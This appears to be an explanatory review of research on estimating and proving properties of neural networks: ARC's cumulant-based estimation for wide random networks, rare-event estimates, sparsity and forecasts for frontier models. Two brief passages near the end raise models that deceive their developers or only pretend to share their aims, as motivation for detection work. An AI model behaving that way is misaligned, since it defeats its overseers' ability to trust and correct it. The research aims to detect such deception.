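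For more precision, the method tracks cumulants. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances. Higher orders describe departures from a Gaussian, such as a lopsided distribution or a pattern among three neurons that doesn't appear in any pair of them. If K is the highest order tracked and n is the width, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K.

This works only if the method separately calculates terms that include the same neuron more than once. A neuron's variance, for example, is its covariance with itself, and it does not shrink in wide networks. When K is odd, the method also keeps one summary number from the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these two refinements, the error stopped falling with width and sampling did better than the method.

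Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more work. A third-order table has n³ entries, and passing it through a layer takes about n⁴ steps. For K of 3 or more, a factorised version compresses the tables and reduces the work by a factor of about n, but the work then grows with the square of the depth.

#### Width and depth

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the factorised method needs about n times less work than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, but experiments with ReLUs followed the predicted pattern.

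At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the factorised versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by 8, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling in random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

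These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did little to make the code fast.

Greater width helps here because the errors mostly cancel, and they cancel better when there are more of them. In worst-case proofs, by contrast, wider tables make the bound looser.

#### Rare events

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLUs with units that output 1 if their input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of such a unit is the probability that its input is above 3. They compared the method, with K = 3, to sampling 5,695 runs of the network, which takes a similar number of operations.

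For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling usually gives an estimate of zero, and if the sample happens to include one, the estimate is far too high. The new method's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

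One alternative estimated the mean and variance from samples and assumed a Gaussian distribution. Most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants, which affect the far ends of a distribution more than the middle. However, the rare events in this experiment occur when many random contributions add up to an unusually large number, not because of a hidden trigger.

### What random weights do not show about trained ones

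Training can make patterns important that would be negligible in a network with random weights. Suppose features x and y are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and a third feature z is 1 exactly when x and y differ. Any two of the three features are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three independent tosses. The three-feature neuron from the earlier example, ReLU(x + y + z − 2), would output 1 one time in eight for independent tosses, but it never does for these features. A method that tracked only means and covariances could not distinguish the two cases.

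Third-order cumulants would reveal this pattern, but a similar rule about ten features requires tenth-order cumulants. At width 256, a table of these would have 256^10, or about 10^24, entries, so somebody has to identify the few high-order patterns that matter.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the task to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the "base case". In the inductive step, each training update to the weights would also update some "advice" that identifies the patterns to track. ARC suspects this can work but expects it to be much harder than the base case.

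One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which the advice would describe. The estimator could then calculate with the structure and treat the rest as noise. ARC does not think this works quite as stated. For instance, a model might first compute a hard-to-reverse function of its own weights, and a good description might then have to start from that function's output.

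Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce their estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be partly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

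Real text is a further obstacle because it does not come from a known formula. In a personal account of the research plan, one ARC researcher suggests learning the distribution of inputs from samples while still analysing the model through its weights. The weights get different treatment because training has optimised them to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them, and nothing has optimised the natural data that way. The researcher reports that ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

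### What could make large networks easier

Larger networks might compute in more regular ways, using the same steps for more inputs. The strongest reason to hope for this is that good models handle texts they have never seen. But a checker still may not be able to separate the shared steps from everything else in the weights.

The number of interacting pairs of features may also be much smaller than the number of possible pairs. If each of a million features interacts with only 1,000 others, there are a billion pairs to examine in detail, and the saving for the billion-weight model is again about 20 times. The checker would also have to show that all the other pairs can be ignored, but this may take much less computation per pair than a forward pass. Scoring a pair of features in every attention head takes about 41,000 multiplications, compared with a billion for a forward pass.

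How sparse the interactions are depends partly on the dictionary. Fillingham (2025) points out that separate dictionaries for each layer can have many needless connections, where one feature affects several near-duplicate features in the next layer. The paper introduces a benchmark for measuring this and a type of dictionary that shares weights between layers to reduce it.

#### Sparse experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. This shortens both enumeration and proofs, so it doesn't by itself increase the saving.

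It would help more if different features went to different experts. If a million features were split evenly among 64 experts, with each feature only ever reaching one expert, about 1.6 × 10^10 pairs of features would share an expert, instead of 10^12. Checking those pairs would take slightly less work than running the billion-weight example on its 20 billion tokens. In practice, attention still mixes features from different experts, and the checker also has to account for how the model chooses experts. A layer can pick 8 of 256 experts in about 4 × 10^14 ways.

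#### Training with few connections

A developer can also train a model so that most of its weights are zero. Each neuron then has few inputs, so there are fewer small errors to add up, though a checker still has to confirm where the zeros are. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained such transformers and found small, understandable circuits for several simple tasks. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities, but making the models larger improved the trade-off. They had not found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They did not prove accuracy bounds, so the effect of sparsity on proof length remains unmeasured.

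Some computations are hard to simplify this way. One test of the crosscoder penalty used a network that does modular addition, where each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine. Once the dominant feature's share of a neuron's input exceeded 60%, the dictionary's reconstruction error rose sharply. In the story-writing model, the share could go much higher with only a modest increase in error. If a language model relies on many neurons that need two features at once, forcing each neuron to depend on one would damage the model.

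### What could make them harder

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and depth is a problem for both proofs and estimates. Extra width can compensate for depth in the estimates but not in worst-case bounds.

Larger models also memorise more facts, and facts such as a person's birthday don't follow from any general rule. Suppose the billion-weight model has memorised 10 million facts and the dictionary has a feature for each. There are 10^14 pairs of these features, so checking them all would take 5,000 times as long as enumeration. A proof that handled each fact as a separate case would need only 10 million cases, far fewer than the 20 billion tokens. Memorisation therefore doesn't rule out a saving, but a proof would have to show that most facts don't affect one another.

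### Forecasts about frontier models

Gross forecasts that deployed language models will not get useful compact proofs without retraining. His forecast is about existing models, not every model that somebody could build. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which he co-wrote, supports the practical part of the forecast by stating that the procedure cannot be applied directly to the most capable models.

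ARC is more hopeful, but about a different goal, which is to find estimates that beat sampling for any trained network. It believes that good estimates for frontier models could reveal during training that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, but says it is a long way from training frontier models with such estimates.

This hope rests on a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that reasoning from a system's structure can match any method of estimation, provided one knows how training or some other process selected the system's parameters. They call it bold, and point out that it would apply even to two chess-playing networks. If it is true, one could estimate how often the first network beats the second without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

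The evidence for this is much weaker for trained networks than for random ones. The ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Both forecasts could be right, in which case a developer might get good estimates of how often an unmodified frontier model fails, including failures too rare to find by sampling, but no proof that the estimates are correct. Gross wants developers to change the network until a proof is possible, while ARC wants to record the network's structure as training creates it. Neither approach therefore offers much to an outsider who has only the finished weights of an ordinary model.
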